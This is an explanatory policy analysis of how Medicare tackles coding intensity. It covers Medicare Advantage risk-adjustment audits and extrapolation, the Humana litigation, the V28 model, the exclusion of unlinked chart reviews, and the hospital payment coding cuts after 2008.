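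The audits also run years behind the payments. CMS published its method for auditing 2018 payments in 2024, and by May 2025 it had selected 58 contracts. That month it said it would audit every eligible contract, draw larger samples, hire more medical coders and use better technology. MedPAC counts 355 contracts selected for 2019, while Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* puts the number at about 550. Even with the lower count and the old sample size of 201 people per contract, coders would have to read the records of about 71,000 people, nearly ten times as many as for 2007.

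The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports that two of them found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years. By comparison, CMS recovered about $14 million from the 37 contracts it audited for 2007.

### Extrapolation from the sample to the contract

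Suppose a contract has 50,000 members, and auditors find that Medicare overpaid the insurer by an average of $300 per member in a random sample of 200. If the insurer repays only for the sample, it owes $60,000. If CMS extrapolates the $300 average to all 50,000 members, the insurer owes $15 million, though the auditors review no additional records.

Extrapolation matters even more for deterrence. The table shows how much an insurer with this contract should expect to repay of every $100 it collects for unsupported diagnoses. It assumes that auditors catch every error in the sample and that CMS charges no fine.

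| Contracts audited each year | Repayment for the sample only | Repayment for the whole contract |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $0.02 | $5 |
| All | $0.40 | $100 |

Without fines, unsupported diagnoses stop being profitable only if CMS audits every contract and extrapolates the results. Auditing every contract without extrapolating would leave the insurer with $99.60 of each $100 it was paid for those diagnoses. Extrapolating in one contract in twenty would leave it with $95, though a $15 million bill based on extrapolation would get more attention from its executives than a $60,000 bill without it.

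The law also requires insurers to refund a payment within 60 days of learning that the diagnosis behind it lacks support. But an insurer that never rechecks its submissions will learn of few errors. The government has sued insurers over chart reviews that added diagnoses and never deleted any. Extrapolated audits would give such insurers a financial reason to look for unsupported diagnoses as well as missing ones.

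Extrapolation also multiplies the auditors' own mistakes. If a coder wrongly rejects one $3,000 diagnosis in the sample of 200, the insurer loses $750,000 rather than $3,000. A fair appeal process therefore matters much more when CMS extrapolates.

CMS's narrower pool reduces the multiplier. If auditors draw 200 people from the 5,000 members most likely to have errors, they can extrapolate only to those 5,000, which is 25 times the sample. The insurer keeps any overpayments for the other 45,000 members. The amount it keeps depends on how well the model predicts which members have errors.

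### Sampling error and the confidence bound

A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate for 50,000 people. Suppose 10 percent of members have an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,000 and the rest have none. The true average overpayment is $300, with a standard deviation of $900, so the standard error of the sample average is $900/√200, or about $64. About 95 percent of samples would give an average between $175 and $425. The bill for the same contract could therefore range from $8.8 million to $21.2 million, depending on which members the auditors drew.

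A payer can reduce the risk of overbilling an insurer because of an unlucky sample by collecting the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the average. In this example, the lower bound of a 90 percent interval is $300 − 1.645 × $64, or about $195 per member. The insurer would owe $9.8 million instead of $15 million, about a third less, and only about one sample in twenty would produce a bill above the true overpayment.

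Larger samples reduce that loss. With 800 members instead of 200, the standard error halves and the bill rises to $12.4 million. Dividing the sample by risk score can help too, because members with high scores usually have more diagnoses that could fail.

Using the lower bound especially benefits insurers that make few mistakes. If only 1 percent of members had a $3,000 error, the average overpayment would be $30 and the lower bound would fall below zero, so the insurer would typically owe nothing. An insurer that cheats more gets much less protection. If the share of members with errors rises from 10 to 20 percent, the average overpayment increases by $300 and the lower bound by about $265, so the insurer repays 88 percent of the additional overpayment.

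The choice of bound can thus make a difference of millions of dollars per contract, and CMS did not commit to a particular bound when it adopted extrapolation. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Insurers Prepare to Fight RADV Rule* quotes the agency's plan to use "any statistically valid method" that suits each audit.

### The 2023 rule and the Humana lawsuit

CMS first proposed extrapolation informally in 2010. In 2018 it proposed a rule that would have applied extrapolation to payments as far back as 2011. The final rule, published in February 2023, allowed it only for 2018 and later. CMS thereby gave up any recovery beyond the sampled members for the seven payment years from 2011 to 2017.

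The rule also rejected an offset called the fee-for-service adjuster, which would have let insurers keep some of the overpayments that audits identified. The insurer Humana sued, and on September 25, 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in northern Texas vacated the rule (Mintz, *The RADV Odyssey*, 2025).

The judge ruled on procedural grounds: an agency must give the public a chance to comment on a proposed rule, and the final version must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. In 2018, CMS had justified leaving out the adjuster with a statistical study and with the argument that adjusting audit recoveries was the wrong way to fix inaccurate prices. In 2023, it no longer relied on the study and argued that the law's requirement of accurate payment does not apply to audit recoveries. The judge found that insurers could not have anticipated that legal argument. He also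 found that the error was harmful because insurers had relied on the earlier policy from 2018 to 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*.

He did not decide whether extrapolation is fair or whether CMS owes insurers an adjuster, but his ruling affected audits already under way. Groom Law Group concluded that CMS would have to finish its 2019 audits without extrapolation and with the adjuster. CMS would first have to set the adjuster's amount, which it had never done, and it had never applied an adjuster in an audit it issued.

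The government appealed on November 21, 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025) reports. The government argues that the proposed and final rules did the same thing, and that the "logical outgrowth" test applies to a rule's provisions, not the reasons for them. The *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports the government. On the other side, America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), or AHIP, argues that the public had no opportunity to comment on CMS's new legal position.

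That complaint is hard to reconcile with CMS's 2019 request for comments on whether the Medicare statute requires or prohibits an adjuster, though Judge O'Connor thought the request too vague to count as notice. Even if the government wins this point on appeal, the trial court has yet to decide Humana's two other claims, that CMS acted arbitrarily or unlawfully by omitting the adjuster and that it had no authority to apply the rule to years as early as 2018.

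On November 16, 2026, CMS again proposed changes to the audits, with comments due by January 19, 2027. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that CMS expects to collect an average of about $9 billion per payment year. Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026) reports that the changes are part of a larger anti-fraud package, which CMS says will save $90 billion over ten years.

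CMS could not collect $9 billion without extrapolating from its audit samples. If it audited 550 contracts and sampled 200 people from each, it would have to recover about $82,000 per person sampled, five times what Medicare pays insurers for an average member in a year.

A new rule could fix the procedural fault, but making one takes time. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule CMS RADV audits* notes that insurers must keep their records for at least ten years after a plan year. For 2018, the first year that CMS wanted to extrapolate, that requirement ends after 2028.

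### The fee-for-service adjuster

The adjuster concerns the claims from traditional Medicare, also called fee-for-service Medicare, that CMS uses to set its prices. Insurers say nobody has audited those claims against medical records. If the claims contain unsupported diagnoses, the prices may be too low for patients who really have the conditions.

Suppose a person with diabetes costs $12,000 a year and a person without it costs $8,000. In traditional Medicare, 100 people have a diabetes code, but 20 of them don't have diabetes. The 100 people cost an average of $11,200, so CMS sets the price of a diabetes code at $3,200 instead of the true $4,000.

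An insurer with the same mix, 80 real cases and 20 false ones, receives 100 × $3,200, or $320,000, which exactly covers the extra cost of its 80 real cases. If an audit removes the 20 false codes and recovers the $64,000 paid for them, the insurer is left with $256,000, 20 percent too little. With an ideal adjuster, the audit would recover only the errors beyond those in traditional Medicare, so the insurer would keep the $64,000. A second insurer with 80 real cases and 40 false ones would repay $64,000 of its $384,000 and also end up with $320,000.

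The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on two assumptions about traditional Medicare's data. The first is that people with unsupported codes cost less to treat. If the 20 people do have diabetes and their doctors kept poor notes, they cost $12,000 each and the price of a code stays at $4,000. The second is that no errors have the opposite effect, but real diagnoses missing from the same data raise prices.

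CMS promised an adjuster in 2012 but left its size to a later study. That study concluded that errors in traditional Medicare's claims had no systematic effect on risk scores, so no adjuster was needed. Insurers criticized the study, and some submitted studies of their own. CMS disputed the insurers' findings but decided in 2023 that its policy didn't depend on who was right.

One of its remaining arguments is that an adjuster would be unfair, because if prices are too low, they are too low for every insurer, but only those that CMS audits would be compensated. MedPAC also opposed using audits to fix any bias in the prices. The fairness argument was good when CMS audited 5 percent of contracts a year, but it is much weaker if CMS audits all of them, because an adjuster would then reach every insurer.

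The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive to CMS's legal argument in *UnitedHealthcare v. Becerra* (2021), which concerned the rule that insurers must refund unsupported payments within 60 days. The court held that the requirement of accurate payment governs how CMS designs the risk model and does not limit an insurer's duty to return money. It found no evidence that errors in traditional Medicare's data skewed the prices, and it called the insurer's premise "implausible." The case did not concern RADV audits, but insurers seeking an adjuster in those audits would have to explain why the same reasoning does not apply.

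### Whether the cut and the audit correct the same error twice

CMS also cites the flat cut, which Congress ordered because payments to insurers were too high. CMS considers it unreasonable to read the same law as requiring an offset for payments that are too low. An insurer could cite the cut in favor of an offset, because the coding gap it is meant to compensate for includes unsupported diagnoses. An insurer that has already taken the cut and then repays those diagnoses may be paying for them twice.

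Recovering the payment for an unsupported diagnosis does not correct that diagnosis twice. The insurer in the arthritis example received $4,754 after the cut, and if CMS reruns the same formula without the diagnosis, the insurer repays $4,754. Any double correction comes from the cut to the insurer's other, supported diagnoses, which remains in force after the unsupported ones are removed.

The result depends on how much of the insurer's extra coding is unsupported. The table shows results for an insurer whose patients would have scored 1.000 in traditional Medicare but score 1.103 in its plans, the average that MedPAC projects for 2026. It doesn't account for unsupported diagnoses in traditional Medicare.

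| Source of the extra 0.103 | Score after the 5.9% cut | Score after the cut and a complete audit |
|---|---|---|
| All supported | 1.038 | 1.038 |
| 0.040 unsupported, 0.063 supported | 1.038 | 1.000 |
| All unsupported | 1.038 | 0.941 |

In the middle row, the cut offsets the supported diagnoses and the audit removes the unsupported ones, so together they correct exactly the whole error. In the bottom row, the audit has already corrected the whole error, and the cut takes a further 5.9 percent from an insurer whose remaining diagnoses are all supported. A larger cut would make such underpayment more common. At 9.3 percent, the cut alone brings the score to 1.000, so any unsupported diagnosis an audit then removes pushes the insurer below the right payment.

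Nobody knows which row is closest to the average insurer, because MedPAC cannot say how much unsupported diagnoses and extra coding overlap. The sums still give some idea of the risk. The $9 billion that CMS hopes to collect is about 1.5 percent of Medicare's payments to insurers in 2026. Recovering that share would lower the average score from 1.038 to about 1.023, which is still too high.

The government's brief also cites a CMS estimate that 7 percent of all payments to insurers are overpayments. Recovering that much would lower the average to about 0.965, which would overcorrect. But 7 percent of 2026 payments would be $43 billion, far more than CMS expects to collect and far more than the $10 billion it attributes to unsupported diagnoses.

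Double correction is therefore a weak objection to audits on the scale CMS proposes, at least for the average insurer, but a much stronger one for an insurer that codes exactly as traditional Medicare does. The flat cut already reduces that insurer's payments, and an audit without an adjuster would also recover payments for its unsupported diagnoses, even if these are no more common than in traditional Medicare.

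CMS could avoid the problem by measuring coding intensity after audit recoveries and setting the cut to match what is left. The cut would then shrink as the audits improved. But Congress set a minimum cut of 5.9 percent, so CMS could use such a calculation only to justify a larger one.

### Supported diagnoses that audits leave in place

Even an audit of every diagnosis would not correct for insurers recording more of their members' real conditions than traditional Medicare does. An insurer could search every member's chart for mild conditions, have a clinician confirm each one in person, and pass its audit without an error, and its scores could still be 20 percent above traditional Medicare's.

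Audits may encourage some of this work. If auditors reject a diagnosis because the notes lack detail, the insurer can pay for better notes the next year and keep the payment. This helps if the diagnosis was false and the clinician now drops it. If the patient has the condition but receives no treatment for it, Medicare pays as much as before and the insurer spends more on paperwork.

Collecting $9 billion from audits could reduce the $22 billion that MedPAC projects for coding intensity in 2026 by anywhere from almost nothing to $9 billion, because the overlap between the two amounts is unknown. At least $13 billion would remain. To recover that money, CMS would have to stop paying for some diagnoses that pass an audit, or pay less for all of them.

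## Removing the diagnoses that insurers inflate most

Since 2024, CMS has used the V28 risk model to stop paying for some diagnoses, even when the medical record supports them. From 2027, CMS will also ignore most diagnoses that an insurer finds by searching old medical charts and doesn't connect to a visit. Like the flat cut, these rules apply to every insurer, but insurers that rely more on the excluded diagnoses lose more.

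### How V28 dropped and repriced diagnoses

CMS's Principle 10 for building risk models, which the law firm McDermott Will & Emery quotes, excludes conditions that are "particularly subject to intentional or unintentional discretionary coding variation" or that don't credibly predict costs. CMS used it to remove angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart), protein-calorie malnutrition and a form of artery disease in the legs. MedPAC had found that the 20% of contracts with the highest coding intensity reported angina 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare.

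The number of diagnosis codes that can raise a payment fell from 9,797 to 7,770, according to the Florida insurance group GuideWell. CMS dropped 2,236 codes, including those for mild recurrent depression and hardening of the aorta, and added 209.

Dropping a diagnosis doesn't have to lower payments to an insurer that codes as traditional Medicare does. Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record angina for 10 of every 100 patients, and the formula pays $1,000 for each case. If CMS drops angina from the formula, the $10,000 cost of treating it is still in the claims data, so the formula spreads it over all 100 patients at $100 each. An insurer that records 10 cases per 100 members receives $10,000 before and after the change, while payments to one that records 25 fall from $25,000 to $10,000. In the real formula, part of the cost moves to other diagnoses, which the second insurer may also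 inflate.

An insurer whose members really do have more angina loses money too, because the formula can no longer tell them apart from healthier people.

CMS could hardly drop diabetes, which is common and expensive, so it changed the payment weights. Under the old model, CMS paid insurers more for diabetes with complications than for diabetes without them. MedPAC found that, compared with traditional Medicare, insurers reported uncomplicated diabetes less often and complicated diabetes far more often. V28 gives all three diabetes categories the same weight, and it also gives a group of heart failure categories a single shared weight.

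Suppose uncomplicated diabetes adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost, complicated diabetes adds $4,000, and traditional Medicare has equal numbers of each. Giving both diagnoses the same weight sets the payment for each at $3,000. An insurer then no longer gains $2,000 by relabeling a mild case as a complicated one. But finding a new mild case now pays $3,000 instead of $2,000, so equal weights increase the reward for searching members' charts for diabetes. They also underpay an insurer with unusually sick patients. If 80 percent of its diabetic members have complications, diabetes adds an average of $3,600 to each diabetic member's cost, but the insurer receives only $3,000.

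The American College of Cardiology (2023) objected to both the removals and the equal weights, and warned that they could distort assessments of patients' risk.

### Which insurers V28 affected most

MedPAC tested V28 by scoring the same members for 2024 under the old model and the new one. Johnson reports in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year of the V28 risk model implementation* that insurers' scores were 18 percent higher than traditional Medicare's under the old model and 9 percent higher under V28, a difference of 8.8 percentage points before rounding. Even though V28 counted for only a third of the 2024 payment formula, payments would have been $10 billion higher under the old model alone.

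The table shows the average change for insurers at each level of coding. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of a flat cut of about 7.5 percent, which would also have lowered the overall average by 8.8 points.

| Coding relative to traditional Medicare, old model | Share of members | Change under V28 (points) | Change under a flat cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below | 0.2% | +0.3 | less than −6.7 |
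| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 | about −7.1 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 | about −7.6 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 | about −8.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 | about −8.4 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 | about −8.8 |
| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 | about −9.1 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 | more than −9.3 |

Among the insurers that coded least and most, V28 was much better targeted than a flat cut. It barely affected the lowest coders and took 23.3 points from the highest, but these groups cover very few members. About half of all members belong to insurers that coded 15 to 25 percent above traditional Medicare, where V28 differed only modestly from a flat cut.

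Some critics nevertheless call V28 another across-the-board measure. Healthcare Dive (2026) reports that several MedPAC commissioners worried about its effect on insurers that follow the rules, and that one of them, Tamara Konetzka, called it a "very blunt tool." Johnson, a MedPAC staff member, replied that V28 had made the system fairer.

The table mostly supports Johnson, with one clear exception. Insurers that coded 0 to 5 percent above traditional Medicare lost 7.9 points, more than those that coded 5 to 15 percent above. An insurer that started 3 percent above would end up about 5 percent below after its group's average reduction. The flat 5.9 percent cut would then leave its scores more than 10 percent below what the same patients would have scored in traditional Medicare.

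V28 can also affect insurers with nearly identical totals very differently: three organizations near 14.5 percent ended up anywhere from 0.5 to 11.8 percent. The reduction depends on which diagnoses made up an insurer's extra coding, so an insurer that inflated conditions CMS kept could retain most of its advantage.

### The diagnoses that remain

Johnson also looked at the ten conditions that contributed most to coding differences under the old model. V28 excluded codes that accounted for 30 percent of the total difference in how often insurers and traditional Medicare reported those conditions. The other 70 percent remains, mainly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity. Of the remaining codes, 29 account for 52 percent of the original difference.

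CMS could remove most of the gap in these conditions by dropping a few dozen more codes, but this would be much harder to justify than dropping angina. People with heart failure or chronic lung disease are expensive to treat. If the formula ignored those conditions, insurers would lose money on the members who have them and would do better to enroll healthier people.

The 2024 results reflect V28 before insurers had much time to adapt, because the scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, the year CMS adopted the model. MedPAC had expected coding to grow faster under V28 than under the old model and projected a 6.9-point difference between them in 2024. The actual difference was 8.8 points, which is encouraging, but it can't show how insurers will code after several years under the new rules.

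Between 2014 and 2016, CMS phased in an earlier model that dropped some heavily coded diagnoses, and MedPAC estimates that this reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 points. But coding grew faster than usual during the phase-in, and by 2022 the inflation left after the flat cut was five times its 2016 level. Insurers can try the same under V28, and Georgetown CHIR notes that companies already sell them training, coding manuals and AI tools designed for it.

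### Chart reviews and health risk assessments

CMS can also keep paying for a condition but refuse to count diagnoses from sources that insurers control. The two that matter most are chart reviews and health risk assessments. In a chart review, an insurer's staff or contractors search medical records for diagnoses that the doctor didn't put on the bill. In a health risk assessment, a clinician asks a member about their health, either at a yearly wellness visit or at a home visit that the insurer arranges.

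Chart reviews found 33.2 million conditions among insurers' members in 2022, 9.0 million of which appeared in no hospital or physician record from that year. Health risk assessments found 17.1 million conditions, including 5.7 million for which the member received no treatment that year. MedPAC estimates that diagnoses found only through these two sources brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, or 8 percent of their payments. Coding intensity was 17 percent that year, so the two sources accounted for about half of it.

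Chart reviews can remove unsupported diagnoses as well as add missed ones, but Arnold Ventures' *Comments on the CY 2027 Medicare Advantage Advance Rate Notice* (2026) cites research on billions of visit records in which 97 percent of the changes added diagnoses. Traditional Medicare has no chart reviews, so the added diagnoses increase coding intensity even when those diagnoses would pass an audit.

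In 2016, MedPAC recommended that CMS ignore diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, and it now suggests doing the same with chart reviews. It also proposed using two years of diagnoses to calculate each score, which would narrow the coding gap by making traditional Medicare's records more complete. A doctor in traditional Medicare may record a patient's chronic illness one year but not the next, and two years of diagnoses would still include it.

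Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports tighter rules, wants CMS to exclude health risk assessments done at home. MedPAC attributes $15 billion of payments in 2023 to diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, but about 80 percent of this came from wellness visits, so excluding home visits alone would affect only roughly $3 billion.

### The 2027 exclusion of unlinked chart reviews

CMS chose a narrower rule. When an insurer submits a chart review, it can link the diagnosis to the record of a particular visit or leave it unlinked. CMS requires the diagnosis to come from a face-to-face visit, but it can't check this without a link. MedPAC estimates that 42 percent of chart reviews in 2023 were unlinked.

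In its April *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), CMS decided to stop counting unlinked reviews in 2027 payments. It made an exception for members who had a different Medicare Advantage insurer the year before, because the new insurer may not have the old one's visit records. The exception doesn't cover people who join from traditional Medicare. It still gives insurers a financial reason to search the charts of members who switch from another Medicare Advantage insurer.

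CMS first estimated that the exclusion would lower payments by 1.53 percent, or $7.12 billion. With the exception, it expects to save $6.84 billion.

The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an insurers' lobby group, urged CMS to go ahead with the exclusion if it included "appropriate guardrails," and AHIP (2026) supported limits on unlinked reviews. Most of the comments CMS received, however, opposed an exclusion without exceptions. The lobby groups' support would make sense if insurers expected to keep much of the money.

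### How much insurers can recapture

Fiedler (2026) describes two ways for an insurer to recapture a diagnosis from an unlinked review. The insurer can find the visit that produced the diagnosis and link the two records. If that fails, it can ask a clinician to record the diagnosis at a later visit, such as a health risk assessment.

He has good reasons to think linking is usually possible. Fewer than 0.1 percent of members had an unlinked review in a year when they had no visit records. Some insurers already link nearly all their reviews, which suggests that others don't because they haven't been required to.

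Using records from 2023, MedPAC found a record of a visit by the same patient on the same dates for 80 percent of unlinked reviews, and for 86 percent when it also accepted overlapping dates. CMS, by contrast, could not match about 85 percent of the 88.8 million unlinked reviews that insurers submitted that year.

CMS allowed the dates to differ by up to three days but required the same billing provider, which MedPAC did not. MedPAC's matches show that the patient saw someone that day, but some of those visits may have had nothing to do with the diagnosis. For example, a visit to an eye clinic would not support a diagnosis of heart failure from another doctor's notes.

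The estimated savings depend heavily on which of these results is used. Fiedler cites an estimate that unlinked reviews raised insurers' average risk scores by 1.8 percent in 2021. If each review raises scores by the same amount and insurers can link only 15 percent of them, as CMS's matching suggests, payments fall by 1.53 percent, the same as CMS's forecast. If insurers can link 80 to 86 percent, payments fall by only 0.25 to 0.36 percent, and the yearly savings would be roughly $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion instead of $6.84 billion.

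Even at CMS's lower match rate, insurers could recover payment for many of the 85 percent of reviews that are unmatched by supplying the missing visit records. CMS believes that most of these reviews either belong to an existing visit record or should have come with a new one, and insurers can submit a record even for a service they didn't pay for. MedPAC's conclusion that the actual effect will be much smaller than 1.5 percent therefore seems more likely to be right.

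Fiedler argues that the exclusion could be harmful on balance if insurers succeed at recapture. They would spend money on linking records and arranging visits, then pass part of the cost to the government and their members through higher bids. If they recovered nearly every diagnosis, the government would pay for this work and get almost no reduction in coding intensity.

His argument gives little weight to the fact that a linked diagnosis points to a specific visit, so an auditor knows which record to check and an insurer takes a greater risk by submitting a false one. CMS says it designed the exclusion to improve the integrity of its data, not to reduce coding by a particular amount. By that standard, linking 80 percent of the reviews would be a partial success, even if it saved little money.

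Excluding linked chart reviews as well, as MedPAC suggests, would stop insurers from recovering payments just by matching records, but they could still get doctors to record more diagnoses during visits. Some insurers already send doctors forms that list suspected conditions and pay them for each form or diagnosis. MedPAC also cites a 2025 study by Meyers and colleagues of doctors who joined corporate primary care practices. Risk scores for these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients rose by 25 percent within two years and 35 percent within five, but the patients did not use more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions did not rise. A rule against chart reviews would not remove those diagnoses, because they come from ordinary visits.

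### How insurers responded in 2026

Payments for 2027 depend on diagnoses from 2026, so insurers have had a reason to adapt all year. Soon after the proposal, senior CMS official Alec Aramanda said it signaled the end of the coding "arms race," according to RISE's *Advance Notice fallout*. By March, *How CMS's crackdown on unlinked chart reviews impacts risk adjustment* (2026), from the software company Reveleer, was promoting AI tools that link chart reviews to claims. The actuarial firm Milliman predicted that insurers that link their records in advance would lose significantly less than the average estimate.

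An advertisement and a forecast are weak evidence of what insurers have done, but they show that linking records is an obvious response and that insurers can buy help with it.

A reliable measurement will take longer because insurers have until at least January 31, 2028, to submit data for 2027 payments and can still link any unlinked 2026 reviews. Even if unlinked reviews drop, analysts would need to check whether linked reviews, new visit records and health risk assessments had increased by a similar amount, and whether insurers' risk scores had fallen relative to traditional Medicare's, before concluding that the exclusion had worked.

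## Hospital payment: flat coding cuts and claim reviews

Medicare has used both remedies on the same hospitals. After a change in the payment system led hospitals to record more severe illness, CMS cut every hospital's rates by the same percentage. A few years later, private auditors began reviewing individual stays and taking back payments for admissions they judged unnecessary.

### How finer diagnosis groups raised recorded severity

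Traditional Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount per stay. CMS assigns each stay to a diagnosis group and multiplies the hospital's base rate by the group's weight. The weight reflects how much the average case in that group costs compared with all cases (CMS, Federal Register, 2022). A hospital with a base rate of $6,000 receives $9,000 for a stay with a weight of 1.5. It keeps the difference if treatment costs less and absorbs the loss if it costs more. The average weight of a hospital's stays is its case mix, the counterpart of an insurer's average risk score.

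In October 2007, the start of fiscal year 2008, CMS increased the number of groups from 538 to 745 to pay more for sicker patients. Many conditions that had two payment levels, with and without complications, gained a third for major complications. CMS also revised the list of diagnoses that count as complications, mainly by removing general descriptions of chronic disease. A hospital now earned more if the doctor recorded a specific acute problem than if the doctor named only the underlying disease.

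Hospitals responded within a year. MedPAC's *Documentation and coding improvements* (2010) reports that, among conditions with three payment levels, the share of cases with a major complication rose from 25.9 percent in 2007 to 32.3 percent in 2008, while the share with no complication fell from 33.9 to 27.6 percent. The shift was similar in all but three of the 289 conditions that CMS splits by severity.

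MedPAC officials emphasized that there was no fraud, according to California Healthline's *Recommended Increase in Medicare Pay Lower Than Expected Cost Hike*. Hospitals were mostly recording patients' real medical problems that they had previously left out or described vaguely, so an audit of medical records would have found little to correct.

### Separating better records from sicker patients

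CMS and MedPAC measured the effect by scoring the same year's claims with both the old and the new groups and weights. An invented example shows why this works. Ten patients have a chronic disease, which their doctors describe in general terms for eight and as an acute form for two. The old system gives either description a weight of 1.0, for a total of 10. The new one gives the general description 0.9 and the acute form 1.4, and the total is still 10 because CMS sets the new weights so that the reform alone doesn't change total spending.

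The next year, the doctors name the acute form for four of the ten patients. The total is still 10 under the old system but 11 under the new one. The 10 percent difference comes from better recording. If the hospital had instead started doing more surgery, both totals would have risen.

The new system scored 2008 claims 2.8 percent higher than the old one did. The two systems already differed by 0.3 percent on 2007 claims, before hospitals had any reason to change their records, so CMS and MedPAC put the coding effect at 2.5 percent. By 2009, the coding effect had reached 5.4 percent.

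This method can mistake worse health for better recording. If two more of the ten patients really had developed the acute form, the totals would also have been 10 and 11. But it is hard to believe that patients with nearly every kind of condition became sicker in the very year that CMS began paying more for complications. CMS also had a firmer basis for this estimate than it has for insurers, because it could compare two scores for the same patients instead of assuming that two different groups were equally healthy.

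### Cuts to future rates and recovery of past overpayments

CMS's actuaries had expected the new groups to raise payments by 4.8 percent through coding alone, and the agency planned to offset this with cuts of 1.2, 1.8 and 1.8 percentage points over three years. Two days before the new groups took effect, Congress reduced the first two cuts to 0.6 and 0.9 points. It also required CMS to later recover, with interest, any overpayments from 2008 and 2009.

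MedPAC (2011) reported that, even after those smaller cuts, payments were 1.9 percent too high in 2008 and 3.9 percent too high in 2009. The overpayments totaled 5.8 percent of a year's payments, or about $6.9 billion. CMS therefore needed a permanent cut of 3.9 percent to stop further overpayments and temporary cuts totaling 5.8 percent to recover the past ones.

CMS began with a temporary cut of 2.9 percent in 2011 and postponed the permanent one, because cutting payments by 6.8 percent in a single year would have disrupted many hospitals' finances. It didn't complete the permanent cut until 2013, and it had no legal power to recover its overpayments from 2010 to 2012. Congress then ordered it to recover $11 billion by 2017.

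| Fiscal year | Change to all hospitals' rates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 and 2009 | −0.6, then −0.9 points | Offset expected coding growth |
| 2010 | None | |
| 2011 | −2.9% (temporary) | Recover half of the 2008–09 overpayments |
| 2012 and 2013 | Remaining adjustments | Finish that recovery and stop further overpayments |
| 2014 to 2016 | −0.8% each year | Recover the $11 billion |
| 2017 | −1.5% | Recover the rest of the $11 billion |
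| 2018 to 2023 | +0.4588 points, then +0.5 points each year | Reverse the cuts of 2014–17 |

Each cut from 2014 to 2017 stayed in the rates, so the yearly savings grew from about $1 billion to $5 billion. CMS's *Estimate of Medicare Documentation and Coding Adjustments* (2016) puts total savings at $10.95 billion. The last cut was larger than the others because another 0.8 percent cut would not have reached the target.

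CMS had planned to reverse these cuts with a single increase in 2018. Congress instead spread the reversal over six years and later reduced the first increase. The increases add up to 2.96 points, about 0.94 points less than the cuts. The hospitals' trade association, AHA, says in its *Summary of Hospital Inpatient PPS Final Rule for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021) that the increases only "partially restore" what hospitals lost.

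The delay cost hospitals more than the missing 0.94 points suggest. Rates were 3.4 points lower in 2018 than they would have been with a full reversal that year, 2.9 points lower in 2019, and still 0.9 points lower in 2023. At 2017 payment levels, hospitals would have lost roughly $17 billion over the six years, which is more than the $11 billion CMS set out to recover, and no estimate of coding justified the extra loss.

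### The dispute over the estimate

Hospital associations argued that CMS had overestimated the coding effect. Recorded case mix rose by 4.5 percent between 2007 and 2009. If coding alone had raised it by 5.4 percent, as CMS estimated, patients' real severity must have fallen by about 0.8 percent. The associations found this implausible because hospitals were treating more of their simpler cases without admitting them, which should have made the remaining inpatients sicker on average.

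MedPAC replied that case mix had grown an average of only 0.1 percent a year in the decade before the reform and had fallen in five of those ten years. The share of surgical cases also dropped in 2008 and 2009. Surgical groups have much higher weights, and the reform gave hospitals no new reason to report fewer operations, so a small fall in real severity was plausible.

The associations' other, better argument was that hospitals may have stopped recording diagnoses that counted only under the old system. This would have lowered the old system's score and made the gap between the two systems look too large. MedPAC found that this could have inflated the estimate by up to 0.36 points, and it lowered its range for the overpayments to between $6.0 billion and $6.9 billion.

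The associations also proposed having expert coders recode a sample of medical records from each year to show how much patients had really changed. MedPAC rejected this because some hospitals had hired specialists to get doctors to write more specific notes. Expert coders would see only the improved notes and couldn't tell whether the patient or the description had changed, a limitation that Medicare's audits of insurers share.

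### What the uniform cut did to hospitals that had not changed

Suppose a hospital receives $30 million a year for Medicare stays and never changed how it records diagnoses. The permanent cuts, which total 5.4 percent, cost it about $1.6 million every year. It also loses about $4.4 million to the recovery of overpayments it never received. Recovering the overpayments from 2008 and 2009 cost it 5.8 percent of a year's Medicare revenue, and the cuts from 2014 to 2017 cost it another 8.7 percent.

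A hospital that raised its recorded severity by the average amount roughly broke even on the permanent cut, and one that raised it by 10 percent still gained about 4 percent. The recoveries were even less fair than the permanent cut, because CMS could have calculated from old claims how much each hospital's recorded severity had risen.

In a presentation, MedPAC (2011) took a different view of fairness, arguing that CMS would treat hospitals and taxpayers fairly by making the change in payment groups fully budget neutral. Budget neutrality protects hospitals as a group but does not help a hospital whose competitors gained the most. MedPAC also warned that if every improvement to the payment system raised spending, the government might stop making improvements, which would hurt hospitals with very sick patients.

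Nobody has published a count of the hospitals that changed nothing, but hospitals responded differently to an earlier price change. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* summarizes a study of stays from 1985 to 1991, which found that for-profit hospitals were more likely to move patients into better-paid groups. The reform's new groups also shifted money between hospitals for legitimate reasons. In *Regulated Revenues and Hospital Behavior*, Gross, Sacarny and colleagues (2024) applied the new rules to pre-reform patients, so changes in coding couldn't affect the result, and found large, lasting changes in payment rates. Some hospitals that lost money on the flat cut may therefore have gained more from the new weights.

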